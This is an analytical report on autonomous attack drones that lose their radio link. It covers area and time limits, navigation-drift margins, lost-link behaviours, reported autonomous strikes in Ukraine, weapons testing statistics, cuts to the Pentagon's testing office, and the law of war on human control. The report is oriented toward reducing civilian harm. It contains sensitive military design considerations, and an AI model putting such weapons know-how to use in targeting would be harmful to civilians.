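Once the radio link is lost, an operator can no longer refuse an attack or call one off, and only the instructions already on board limit what the platform does. People must therefore decide before launch what it may do on its own, and the platform must be able to determine from its own sensors whether it is still within those limits.

### Limits set before launch

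People can limit where and for how long a platform may use force, which kinds of object it may attack, and which actions it may take. An area limit needs a correct position, a time limit needs a clock, and a limit on object type needs a classifier that works in the current conditions. A limit on action, such as allowing the platform to observe but not attack, is the simplest to enforce because it does not depend on sensor data.

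Area and time limits also determine how many chances the classifier gets to make a mistake. Suppose a drone searches for military vehicles in an area that contains only civilian ones, and its classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of them. The area holds 20 vehicles, and 30 more drive in during an hour's search. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ = 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92 percent

where f is the share of civilian vehicles wrongly flagged and n the number of vehicles the drone inspects, assuming independent errors. If a smaller area and a ten-minute limit reduce the number of vehicles to ten, the chance falls to 40 percent with the same classifier. That is still high for a weapon that attacks whatever it flags. The risk is much lower if a person has already picked out one object and the drone may attack nothing else, although the software can still lose track of that object and follow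 another.

### How drift moves a boundary

Suppose the permitted area ends 1 kilometre from a village. A drone has flown 100 kilometres since its last position fix, with a drift of 0.5 percent of the distance, the figure claimed for the flights off California. If that figure is one standard deviation,

σ = 0.005 × 100 km = 500 m

and a margin of three standard deviations is 1.5 kilometres. The village is only two standard deviations from the boundary. If the drone flies up to the boundary according to its own estimate, there is a 2.3 percent chance that it has actually reached the village. Over 100 such flights with independent errors, the chance that at least one reaches the village is about 90 percent. Moving the boundary back to 1.5 kilometres reduces this to about 13 percent. If the drones share a faulty map, however, they could all cross together.

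The margin grows with the distance since the last fix. The right-hand column assumes 4.2 percent drift, the worst odometry result among the SPRIN-D competition flights. Those flights were only about a kilometre long, so their drift is a rough guide to drift over longer distances.

| Distance since last fix (km) | Three-σ margin at 0.5% drift (km) | Three-σ margin at 4.2% drift (km) |
|---|---|---|
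| 20 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 67 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 12.6 |
| 200 | 3.0 | 25.2 |

Even at the lower rate, a boundary 1 kilometre from the village has a three-σ margin for only the first 67 kilometres. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that if a drone flies, for example, 200 kilometres on its own, an error on the way could make it a danger to civilians or friendly forces.

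The boundary must also allow for the drone's turning time and the reach of its weapon. If the drone flies at 30 metres per second and needs ten seconds to turn away, it travels up to another 300 metres. With an assumed 100 metres for blast and fragments, the margin after 100 kilometres becomes 1.9 kilometres.

If the drone gets a position fix with a σ of 20 metres and then flies 10 kilometres, its σ grows to 54 metres and the three-σ margin is about 160 metres, so the original boundary is adequate. After 100 kilometres without a fix, an area 3 kilometres across would have no usable interior. A fixed line on a map is therefore a poor way to set the limit. The software should shrink the permitted area as uncertainty grows, and forbid attacks once none of the area is left.

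This safeguard fails if spoofing leaves the software confident of a false position, because it may then allow an attack over the village.

### The age of the approval

Time limits are easier to enforce than area limits under jamming, because an ordinary onboard clock can measure flight time without outside signals. A time limit also restricts how far a lost platform can go. In ten minutes, a drone with an airspeed of 30 metres per second can travel 18 kilometres, or 24 with a tailwind of 10 metres per second.

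The age of the approval needs its own limit, because people move even when the target does not. Suppose people arrive at a building at random, on average one every 20 minutes. The chance that someone has arrived since the approver last saw it is

1 − e^(−t/20)

where t is the time in minutes. It is 22 percent after five minutes, 78 percent after half an hour and 95 percent after an hour. Some of these people will have left again, but an approver who saw an empty building can no longer assume that it is empty.

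The time limit should run from the last observation of the target, which may be much earlier than the approval. If a commander approves an attack based on a two-day-old image and the drone flies for an hour, the information is 49 hours old on impact. A rule that approvals expire after one hour would not prevent this.

The right time limit depends on how quickly the surroundings change. A commander might accept an hour for a radar on an empty hill, but not for a bridge that people use all day. The platform must have a safe action to take when the time runs out.

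### What a platform does when the link fails

Lost-link behaviour is what a platform does after losing contact with its operator. The common options depend on different assumptions and can endanger different people.

| Behaviour | What it assumes | Whom it may endanger |
|---|---|---|
| Return | A trustworthy position, enough fuel and a safe route | The launch crew and people near the landing place, especially if the platform is still armed |
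| Wait | The link will come back before the fuel runs out, and the platform can hold its place | People below if it drifts away or falls |
| Land | Clear ground below | People at the landing place and anyone who later finds the explosives |
| Continue | The approval still holds, and the platform can find the right object | People who have arrived since the approval, and people near a wrongly identified object |
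| End the mission by crashing or self-destructing | An empty place to come down | People below and anyone who finds an unexploded warhead |

Returning home is less cautious than it sounds, because a force that jams the radio link often jams satellite navigation too. If the platform travels 100 kilometres out and 100 back without a position fix, a drift of 0.5 percent of the distance travelled gives a position error with a standard deviation (σ) of 1 kilometre at home. A false satellite signal could also make the platform land in the wrong place, as Iran claims to have done with the RQ-170 drone.

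Evidence that drones can return without GPS is limited. CSIS describes a three-mile test flight in which a drone fitted with the Ukrainian ZIR system came back to its starting point. Because heading errors can cancel on an out-and-back route, the return is weak evidence of accuracy along the route.

Waiting for the link to return only postpones the problem, since a drone that has fuel for 20 minutes and needs 15 to get home can wait just five before it has to do something else. Landing or crashing may leave a live weapon behind, as happened in Finland. Ukrainian officials say some Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia stayed intact because they failed to detonate.

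The main military objection to having drones return, wait or land when the link is lost is that an enemy could stop every attack with a jammer. Letting a drone keep flying, but not choose what to attack, preserves much of the military benefit. CSIS describes a Ukrainian targeting system, VGI-9, whose operator can set the drone to hold its height, speed and direction when interference begins. The drone then flies through the jammed area instead of crashing, and the operator looks for a target on the other side.

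In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, some drones apparently continued to attack after losing their signal. Ukraine says that these drones followed a planned route using AI, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets, according to UNIAN. The same behaviour would be much more dangerous on a public road than on an air base, where parked military aircraft are distinctive and few civilians are likely to be among them.

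Designers must also decide how long the radio link can be silent before the drone treats it as lost. With a ten-second threshold, a drone flying at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres before it reacts. A shorter threshold would make it abandon missions during brief interruptions. A reviewer should ask what the threshold is, and how the drone behaves at each stage of the mission when the radio link fails alone and when satellite navigation fails with it.

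### How Ukrainian drones complete an attack

Ukraine has widely used a narrow form of autonomy that takes over at the end of a drone's flight. An operator steers the drone towards the target area and marks an object in the video. The software then follows that object in the camera image and steers the drone towards it, even if the radio link fails. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, calls the function "very useful" because operators often lose the signal before impact.

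The operator is involved until the software locks on, but can't intervene once the link has failed. If the drone locks on from 1 kilometre away and flies at the earlier assumed speed of 25 metres per second, the operator's approval is about 40 seconds old on impact. The maker of ZIR says its system can operate autonomously from up to 3 kilometres away, a distance that would take two minutes to fly. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second could cover about 170 metres in that time, enough to reach the target from well outside the camera's view. The risk is still much smaller than with a drone that attacks coordinates entered five hours earlier.

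The success rates mentioned earlier, 70–80 percent with autonomous navigation and 10–20 percent without it, come from interviews for a CSIS study published in March 2025. The study also reports that highly skilled operators succeed 30–50 percent of the time when flying manually. Compared with that rate, autonomous navigation raises success by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7, less than the three- to fourfold improvement that CSIS gives in general. Much of the gain may therefore come from bringing average operators up to the level of experts.

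These rates are a poor measure of the danger to civilians. A strike can count as successful if it misses the point the operator marked but lands within what operators call a "reasonable impact radius". A force could also raise its success rate without reducing the harm from the attacks that fail. To assess the danger, a reviewer would need to know where the other 20–30 percent of drones came down and how often the software switched to the wrong object.

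Other evidence from the same period is less favourable. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that both Russia and Ukraine had difficulty using machine-learning drones at the front in 2024 and early 2025. Russia's Lancet-3 reportedly had glitches when locking on to targets. The technology has since spread. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, which summarises a New York Times report, describes the Bumblebee, a drone that can hit its target despite heavy jamming, even after losing contact with its pilot. This account does not establish how reliably the drone does so.

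Some developers want pilots to do less. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law told CSIS that it hopes pilots will eventually only launch the drone and mark a point on the map. The drone would fly there, drop its bomb and return in radio silence. The pilot would approve only a place, and the software would choose what to attack there. Area limits and classifier errors matter little when an operator has marked one vehicle, but under this arrangement they would largely determine who is at risk.

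### Whether anyone can cancel the attack

An operator can cancel an attack only if the order reaches the drone in time. According to CSIS, Russian forces protect valuable equipment with jammers that have a range of 200 to 300 metres, and drone signals can be delayed by two to three seconds. At 25 metres per second, a drone needs 8 to 12 seconds to fly from the edge of the jammed area to its target. Allowing for the signal delay, the operator has to send the order about 10 to 15 seconds before impact. If a child runs into view after that, the operator may no longer be able to stop the drone.

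Even with a working link, operators may have limited control after the software locks on. CSIS says that operators can override autonomous functions, but its description of VGI-9 mentions only small adjustments to the drone's course in the final approach. A small adjustment might move the impact from one part of a tank to another without sparing someone beside it. A reviewer should ask to see an operator abort an attack after lock-on, and find out how late an abort order still works.

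Ukrainian accounts of interceptor drones, which attack other drones in the air, are more reassuring. *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that a person selects the target, starts the attack and can always cancel it, though this can only be true while the link works. According to 24 Kanal, Ukraine's defence ministry says that up to 95 percent of the interception process can be automated with an operator still choosing the target. This percentage does not show how much control remains, because choosing the target may be a small part of the process but the most important decision.

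Software could also abandon an attack without an order, such as when it loses sight of the marked object or detects people nearby. This would preserve some protection after the link fails, but detectors often miss people seen from the air. A drone that breaks off needs somewhere safe to go, and in the last few seconds of an attack there may be nowhere.

### Staying connected by fibre or satellite

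One way to avoid these problems is to keep the operator connected. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable as it flies, and the cable carries video to the operator and commands to the drone. Radio jamming cannot interrupt this link, so the operator can watch and steer the drone until impact. Russia and Ukraine turned to these drones when machine-learning drones proved difficult to use at the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

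*When GPS Goes Dark* (Hamel, 2026) says that the cable restricts the drone's range, adds weight and snags easily, that a single cut disables it, and that it can reveal the operator. Hamel acknowledges that he founded a company that sells autonomous systems, so he has an interest in presenting fibre as a stopgap. But these limitations follow largely from the use of a cable. At an assumed 100 grams per kilometre, 20 kilometres of cable weighs 2 kilograms, which the drone cannot use for batteries or explosives. The cable is also more likely to break on longer routes and on those with more trees and buildings.

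A fibre-optic drone still needs a lost-link behaviour. If the cable breaks and the drone has no other navigation, it may fall, which limits how far it can stray. Adding autonomous guidance as a backup would again raise questions about what the drone may attack on its own.

Satellite internet gives much greater range. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes the Zozulia, a heavy attack drone that crews can control from anywhere in Ukraine. Operators can therefore stay far from the front, which is important because drone pilots are prime targets in this war. But the link can still fail at the critical moment, even without jamming. Zhluktenko says that steep dives and sharp manoeuvres sometimes break the Starlink connection on another drone, the Hornet, which then relies on target lock to finish the attack.

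Distance alone does not rule out human control of a drone's final approach. CSIS reports that operators of the Lyutyi, a long-range Ukrainian drone, mainly steer the final approach by hand, and one operator described a target more than 1,250 kilometres away. Ukrainian officials would not explain how the link works, so its reliability is unknown. Still, the case is a reason to question claims that a long-range weapon must choose its own target because nobody can stay in contact with it.

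### Claims of fully autonomous attacks

The earliest claimed case is a Ukrainian test in mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that two Russian soldiers died. The journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and treats the claim as unconfirmed.

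These accounts all go back to one New Scientist article of 10 June 2026, so they are not independent evidence. The article's source was a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The claim is plausible, since the drones would not have needed to tell soldiers from civilians, but one industry source speaking two years later is not enough to establish it.

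If the account is accurate, the area was almost the only limit on these drones. A navigation error could have taken them to people outside it, and they would have attacked a medic or a surrendering soldier inside it as they would anyone else.

The evidence is stronger for a Russian attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), in the New York Times, reports the findings of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. They say people programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and choose its exact target there, probably propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their reasons. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and none of the roughly six in the group was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside, with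 stored terrain images and code that they said showed which objects the drone had been trained to recognise.

Radio silence and missing antennas indicate that nobody was steering the drones by radio, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates could show the same signs. The computer could have used the terrain images only to navigate. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, calls the Nvidia module the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The recognition code would be better evidence that this weapon chose its own target, but the published account of it relies on what Ukrainian officials and experts said they found.

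New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza notes that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The evidence supports the conclusion that Russia was testing self-targeting drones in the city, and the fatal drone was probably one of them. Independent examination of the fatal drone's code would make the evidence much stronger. Other reports, such as *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), concern the same strike.

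Nobody could call the drone back, but whether to call it fully autonomous depends partly on what counts as the target. People selected the petrol station, and the software selected the tank or pump to hit within it. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, describes the weapon as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

Kramer reports that the drone hit a wall as it tried to reach the station, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says it missed its intended target and exploded near a neighbouring building. The deaths do not appear to have resulted from a recognition error, and a better classifier would not have prevented the crash. An area limit could not have kept the drone a safe distance from civilians either, because people had sent it to a petrol station in a city.

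In Russian-occupied Crimea, Ukraine is testing systems that select targets independently, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza had found no reports of deaths from them by late August 2026.

Some experts argue that weapons of this kind could be safer than unguided bombs and shells, which cannot react to what is below them. For that to be true, the weapon must detect people near its target and be programmed to abort the attack when it does. The drones in Zaporizhzhia had cameras, but the image recognition that investigators described was for finding targets.

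## Testing a platform before it is fielded

Before a force relies on a weapon to stay inside its boundary or to break off an attack when people are nearby, it has to test whether the weapon does so. A sound evaluation starts with cheap tests under controlled conditions and moves step by step towards real use, with each pass justifying only the next step.

| Step | Evidence that counts | What a pass leaves open |
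|---|---|---|
| Define the conditions of use | A written list of places, weather, interference, targets and limits | Whether the platform can cope with them |
| Test components | Measured errors of each sensor and program in those conditions | Whether the parts work together |
| Simulate | Predictions that later match real flights | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Test the whole system under interference | Real flights with jamming and spoofing, checked against an independent record of position | New places and new kinds of interference |
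| Test with its real operators | Ordinary crews who catch planted mistakes and abort attacks | How crews behave under fire or after months of routine |
| Field within limits | Results from a few platforms used only in tested conditions | Use outside those limits |
| Monitor | Failures counted against all sorties | Failures that nobody notices |

### Deciding what counts as a failure

"Works without GPS" is too vague to test. A testable requirement would be that the platform's estimated position stays within 100 metres of its true position on 95 percent of 50-kilometre flights over farmland, by day and night, with GNSS jammed from take-off. Reviewers can also see that this requirement does not cover flights over forest or sea.

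Testers need to define failure with the same care. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts jamming, spoofing, decoys and human error among the causes of failure. Developers may be tempted to exclude test flights that fail for these reasons as unrepresentative. If a platform fails on 10 of 100 test flights, six of them because of jamming, excluding those six lowers the failure rate from 10 percent to about 4 percent (4 of 94).

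### Components and simulation

Component tests make faults easy to trace and should supply the σ values that the navigation filter uses. But a developer's own tests can miss a lot. Defense Daily's *Upgrading Current GPS Ground System "Now a Viable Option"* describes OCX, a system RTX built to control GPS satellites. The US government accepted it in 2025, and government-led testing then replaced the contractor's. Problems continued, and the Pentagon cancelled OCX in 2026.

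Even a test on a complete aircraft can leave out an important function. The US military is introducing receiver cards for M-code, a more secure military GPS signal. In initial tests on the Army's Gray Eagle drone, one card was not accurate enough. Breaking Defense reported in July 2026 that officials had fixed this fault but were still working on other software problems. According to the 2025 annual report of the Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E (Director, Operational Test and Evaluation), the Gray Eagle does not pass data to GPS-guided weapons. The card therefore also needs testing on an aircraft that does, such as the B-2 bomber.

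A simulator can run thousands of missions overnight, including some too dangerous to fly, but it contains only the conditions its developers put in. If the simulated ground comes from the same map the drone carries, the tests will not show how terrain matching performs when the map is outdated. If the simulated sensor errors are independent, the tests will overstate how well fusion works in places where the real errors share a cause.

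Running more simulations does not reveal failures caused by conditions the simulator omits. Suppose one in 200 real missions encounters a kind of interference that is missing from the simulator, and the platform always fails when this happens. Testers who saw no failures in a million simulated missions would estimate a failure rate below 3 in a million, but the real rate would be at least 5 in 1,000.

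Testers can check a simulator by using it to predict the results of real flights before they take place. If the predicted position error is 20 metres and the measured error is 60, the simulator's results for other conditions deserve little weight. Simulation is more useful for finding faults than for estimating how often they occur, because engineers can investigate a simulated failure even if the simulator gets its frequency wrong.

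### Flying under interference

Testers should jam the satellite signal and the radio link, both separately and together. They should also restore the satellite signal in mid-flight, because a filter is most likely to accept a large false reading just after an outage. Tests of gradual spoofing need long flights because the position error takes time to build up.

To measure these errors, testers need a record of the true position that does not depend on the jammed signal, such as one from ground tracking radar. They can instead block satellite positions in the platform's software while a separate receiver records the route. This gives an accurate record but does not test how the platform's own receiver behaves as noise overwhelms the signal, so an evaluation needs both kinds of flight.

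### How many flights are enough

If a platform fails on a share *p* of flights and the flights are independent, the chance of completing *n* flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can find the value of *p* at which this chance is 5 percent and say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher. For 300 flights without a failure, the limit is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1 percent

A quick approximation is 3/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 flights without a failure.

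| Independent flights | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure | Failures in 10,000 sorties at the no-failure limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 10 |

Showing that a platform's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 flights if none fail and about 4,700 if one does. A platform that fails once in 1,000 flights would still fail about ten times in 10,000 sorties. That may be acceptable if each failure is a lost surveillance drone, but an attack on the wrong building is far more serious.

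Unreliable platforms can also pass short tests. A platform that fails on average once in 200 flights, five times the rate of 1 in 1,000, has a 22 percent chance of completing 300 flights without a failure.

These calculations do not apply to a new region if all the flights took place over one range, because those flights shared the same terrain, map and radio environment. Suppose terrain matching fails in one region in ten because the ground is too flat. All 300 flights over a hilly range could succeed, and the developer would learn nothing about the flat regions. Flying once in each of 30 randomly chosen regions would give a 96 percent chance of revealing the problem. Similarly, 300 flights by one drone cannot reveal that the factory installs one sensor in ten badly.

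### Operators and the drone-boat collision

The crews who will use a platform should take part in its tests, because its developers already know its weak points. Testers can plant wrong recommendations and ask for aborts at unexpected moments. Small samples are a problem here too, because a crew that rejects all 20 planted mistakes could still accept as many as 14 percent of such mistakes in the long run.

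Two US Navy tests in the summer of 2025 showed how software and human errors can combine. In July, an autonomous boat stalled off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters. The boats came from rivals Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes this as apparently the first high-profile accidental collision between drone vessels.

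Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had accelerated after someone accidentally sent a command that started its engine. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) attributes the Navy's setbacks to software issues, communication failures and human error.

Those causes are too broad for a buyer to know what to change. An explanation of the collision has to cover both why the first boat stalled and why the second failed to avoid it. The video shows the impact but not whether the second boat's sensors detected the first. If each company had tested only its own boat, neither would have seen what happens when the other's boat stops in its path. The Navy did at least discover these problems in tests, where a collision does much less harm than in combat.

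### Retesting after a change

Test results apply only to the version of the system that produced them. A new map may be offset from the old one by several metres. Retraining a classifier on a new enemy vehicle may make it confuse two types it used to distinguish, because retraining changes values that affect every category. Changing a single standard deviation (σ) in the navigation filter changes which readings the filter rejects.

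The US directive therefore requires testing after software changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. It also requires monitoring to identify when a new operating environment makes more tests necessary. Engineers can start by running the new software on sensor recordings from earlier flights, which is quick and can catch many faults. But if the new software would have turned left where the old software turned right, the recording does not show what the sensors would have detected after the left turn.

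Frequent software updates make it hard to collect a large sample of flights on any one version. At 100 flights a week, 3,000 flights take 30 weeks, so a platform that is updated monthly never completes that many on a single version. Earlier flights can still count as evidence for parts that an update cannot affect. A reviewer should ask who decided which parts those are and how they checked.

Moving software to a different aircraft also requires new tests. According to The Vanguard USA, the US Navy says the software behind its ship landing without GPS works with nearly any drone flight computer and can scale from small quadcopters to large combat aircraft. Even if the software runs on an aircraft's computer, each type of aircraft needs its own landing tests, because a large, fast drone has less time to correct its approach than a small quadcopter.

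### Limited fielding and accident records

At first, a force should use only a few platforms, in the conditions it has tested, and decide in advance what would make it stop using them. If the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of four or more failures in the first 1,000 sorties is about 2 percent, so four failures would be good reason to suspend use and investigate. The force also has to look for failures that are less obvious than a crash, such as an attack on the wrong building that the crew reported as a success.

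An investigator needs records that can answer several questions.

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Where was the platform, and what position did it calculate? | Sensor readings, including rejected ones; estimated position and σ; an outside track, such as radar |
| Why did it take that route or select that object? | Images, labels, confidence scores, target list and area limits |
| Which version was it? | Software, map and classifier versions; settings at launch; maintenance history |
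| What did people see and order? | A copy of the operator's display; approvals and commands with their times |
| Could anyone have stopped it? | Status of the radio link and the lost-link behaviour that followed |

All these records need a common clock. If the clock on the operator's console is two seconds ahead of the drone's, an abort order sent one second before lock-on will appear to have been sent one second after it.

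A weapon may destroy its onboard records when it explodes, so it should transmit a summary while the link works. At 100 bytes per entry and ten entries a second, the summary would take up 3.6 megabytes an hour and use only 8 percent of a partly jammed link that carries 0.1 megabits per second. A force that requires radio silence would have to do without this summary and rely more on outside tracking.

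### American alternatives to GPS

A platform also has to work with the aircraft or ship that launches it, which is difficult to test if the two receive their navigation equipment at different times. The Vanguard USA's *GAO finds Pentagon GPS backup efforts fragmented* reports on a GAO audit released on 7 October 2026. The Army, Navy and Air Force are each developing alternatives to GPS, including receivers for other satellites and automated observations of the stars, and GAO found that they coordinate this work poorly. Congress created a council to oversee the work, but each service controls its own budget. In 2022, GAO found that four of five alternatives in development lacked a complete business case, and that the council had no goals for measuring progress.

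GAO expects some bombs and missiles to get M-code before the aircraft, ships and vehicles that launch them. A launching platform usually passes its position to the weapon, so the mismatch could cause synchronization problems before and after launch. A missile that passes its tests on an upgraded aircraft might therefore fail on one without the upgrade.

The Army and Navy are already fielding M-code receivers in ground vehicles, ships and Army aircraft, but SatNews' *GAO Report Finds Full Deployment of Secure Military GPS Receivers Delayed* (2026) puts full deployment at 2049 or later. GAO recommended that the Army, the Navy and the Department of the Air Force identify programmes they could consolidate and plan how to do it, and the Pentagon accepted all three recommendations. These findings concern coordination and schedules, so they are not evidence that any of the alternatives navigates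 badly.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

The Pentagon has also reduced its capacity to test weapons independently of the people who develop and buy them. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered deep cuts to its testing office, DOT&E. He said the office had redundant functions that slowed the deployment of weapons, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year from the cuts.

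The office's civilian posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a higher figure of 126 authorised posts before the cuts. The initial reduction was therefore 66 percent from GAO's starting figure or 76 percent from Military Times' figure.

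The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. In February 2026 its list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. Staff told GAO that the armed services could use this route to avoid some tests required by law. Staff also reported gaps in expertise, including in electronic warfare, which covers jamming and spoofing.

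GAO's audit identified a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but did not confirm any case of this. The armed services still have their own test teams. In t3n's *Auf die Hälfte reduziert*, Mark Cancian, who worked with the testing office while at the Pentagon, says testing may miss some problems that would appear in combat, but will not become ineffective.

Outside reviewers have also lost access to evidence. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) says that on 30 July 2026 the office restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses. This concern is reasonable, since an enemy could use a list of receivers that fail under jamming to decide where to jam. But restricting old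 reports offers little protection, because anyone could have copied them while they were public. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) adds that the law requires the office to publish the annual reports it sends to Congress.

### Whether early fielding teaches more

Hegseth has defended the emphasis on speed by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Long testing leaves troops with older equipment, and an enemy may change its jamming before the tests are over. Field use can also produce evidence much faster. A test range that manages five flights a day needs 600 days for 3,000 flights, while a force that flies 500 sorties a day needs six.

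The older, slower system also had an unimpressive record. In *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), GAO's Shelby Oakley says that problems with buying and testing weapons have persisted for 35 years.

The main objection is that failures in the field can harm people. With a failure rate of 1 percent, those 3,000 sorties would include about 30 failures. A crew notices when its supply robot stops and can report the fault, but a weapon that hits the wrong building may kill people without its crew ever finding out. Units in combat also have little time to keep the records that would let engineers learn from failures.

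In December 2025, GAO recommended that testers help plan a programme from the start, test the system in repeated rounds with digital twins (computer models of it), and collect user feedback throughout. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. According to GAO's summary, it rejected the recommendation that the Navy set out how it would obtain user feedback. This approach could shorten testing, but digital twins have the same limits as other simulators.

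Early fielding is easier to justify for navigation than for target selection, because a person can still control the attack while engineers learn how the platform navigates. A force could test target selection without letting the software attack. During surveillance flights, the software would record which objects it would have attacked, and analysts would later check those choices against the images and other evidence. After 3,000 such flights, reviewers would know much more about the software's mistakes without anyone having been killed by them.

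## National and international rules on human control

A force can test how often its weapon attacks the wrong object, but whether it may use the weapon depends on law and policy. International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, limits what any force may attack and how. The United States has added its own rules for approving autonomous weapons, and governments have discussed an international agreement on such weapons for more than ten years.

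A hypothetical case makes the rules easier to compare. A drone operator approves attacks on military trucks in a 3-by-4-kilometre rectangle of farmland between 14:00 and 15:00. At 14:10, jamming cuts off GPS and the radio link. At 14:35, the drone's software labels a vehicle as a military truck. No person has seen this vehicle, and nobody can call the drone back.

### What humanitarian law requires

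Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that Russia, Ukraine and China have joined but the United States and Israel have not. The basic rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions are also part of customary law, which binds every state. These rules require the people who plan and decide on an attack to make certain judgements, which in this case they had to make before 14:10. The rules do not mention autonomy or require anyone to watch a weapon until it hits.

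Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. An army truck carrying shells qualifies, but an army ambulance does not. A commander who approves attacks on a type of object is therefore predicting that nearly everything of that type in the area will be a lawful target for the next hour. That prediction is more likely to be correct for air-defence radars than for trucks.

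The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but no treaty sets a percentage at which doubt begins. If the software attacks vehicles that it rates as 90 percent likely to be military trucks, and that score is well calibrated, about one attack in ten will hit something else.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose a commander permits a drone to attack military trucks inside a rectangle. Ten trucks use the area, eight on empty tracks and two beside a market, where a strike would kill about six civilians. The average is 1.2 civilian deaths per truck, but each strike would kill either nobody or about six people, and six deaths for one truck may well be excessive. If the commander removes the market from the permitted area, the drone can still attack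 eight of the ten trucks and the expected harm falls to almost nothing, provided the drone can still locate the market.

Lawyers disagree about whether the legal "attack" by an autonomous drone is its launch or each strike it makes. If it is the launch, the commander can weigh everything the drone might do in a single judgement beforehand. If it is each strike, that judgement has to be good enough for every place where the drone might find a target.

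The duty to take precautions is the hardest to meet after the link fails. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and must cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. At 14:35 nobody can do either. The commander's defenders could argue that verification was no longer feasible and that nothing had become apparent to anyone. But the commander could have expected jamming and may have had alternatives at 14:00, such as marking one particular truck, using a drone with a fibre link, or programming this drone to leave if it lost contact. If none of these was practicable and the trucks were about to supply an attack on a town, the launch could still be lawful.

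Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review each new weapon and determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by this article but requires legal reviews under its own policy. A review of this drone would be inadequate if it assumed a working link, because the drone is expected to operate under jamming.

These duties fall on states and on the people who decide on attacks. Developers have a mostly indirect role, but both depend on the evidence developers supply.

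| Rule | Commander | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Approve a type only where nearly all objects of that type are lawful targets | Report signs that civilians use similar vehicles | Measure how often the software confuses them in those conditions |
| Proportionality | Judge the worst permitted place, not the average | Pass on what the video showed before the link failed | State the weapon's blast radius and how often the software misses people |
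| Precautions | Set the area, time limit and lost-link behaviour before launch | Cancel if necessary while the link works | Build an abort function that works without the link |
| Weapons review | Use the weapon only in the conditions reviewed | Follow the reviewed procedures | Give reviewers all test results, including failures |

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Deputy Defence Secretary Ashton Carter issued the first version in 2012. The January 2023 version classifies weapons by which targets a person has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has chosen.

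Under the Department of Defense's definitions, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a type of target, such as one model of tank, is not. The drone in the example is an autonomous weapon because its operator approved only a type of target and an area. If the operator had marked one truck before the jamming began, the drone would have been semi-autonomous, even with no communications link.

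| What the operator does | Likely category | Senior review required? |
|---|---|---|
| Marks one truck | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Selects a particular convoy | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Approves any military truck in an area | Autonomous | Yes |
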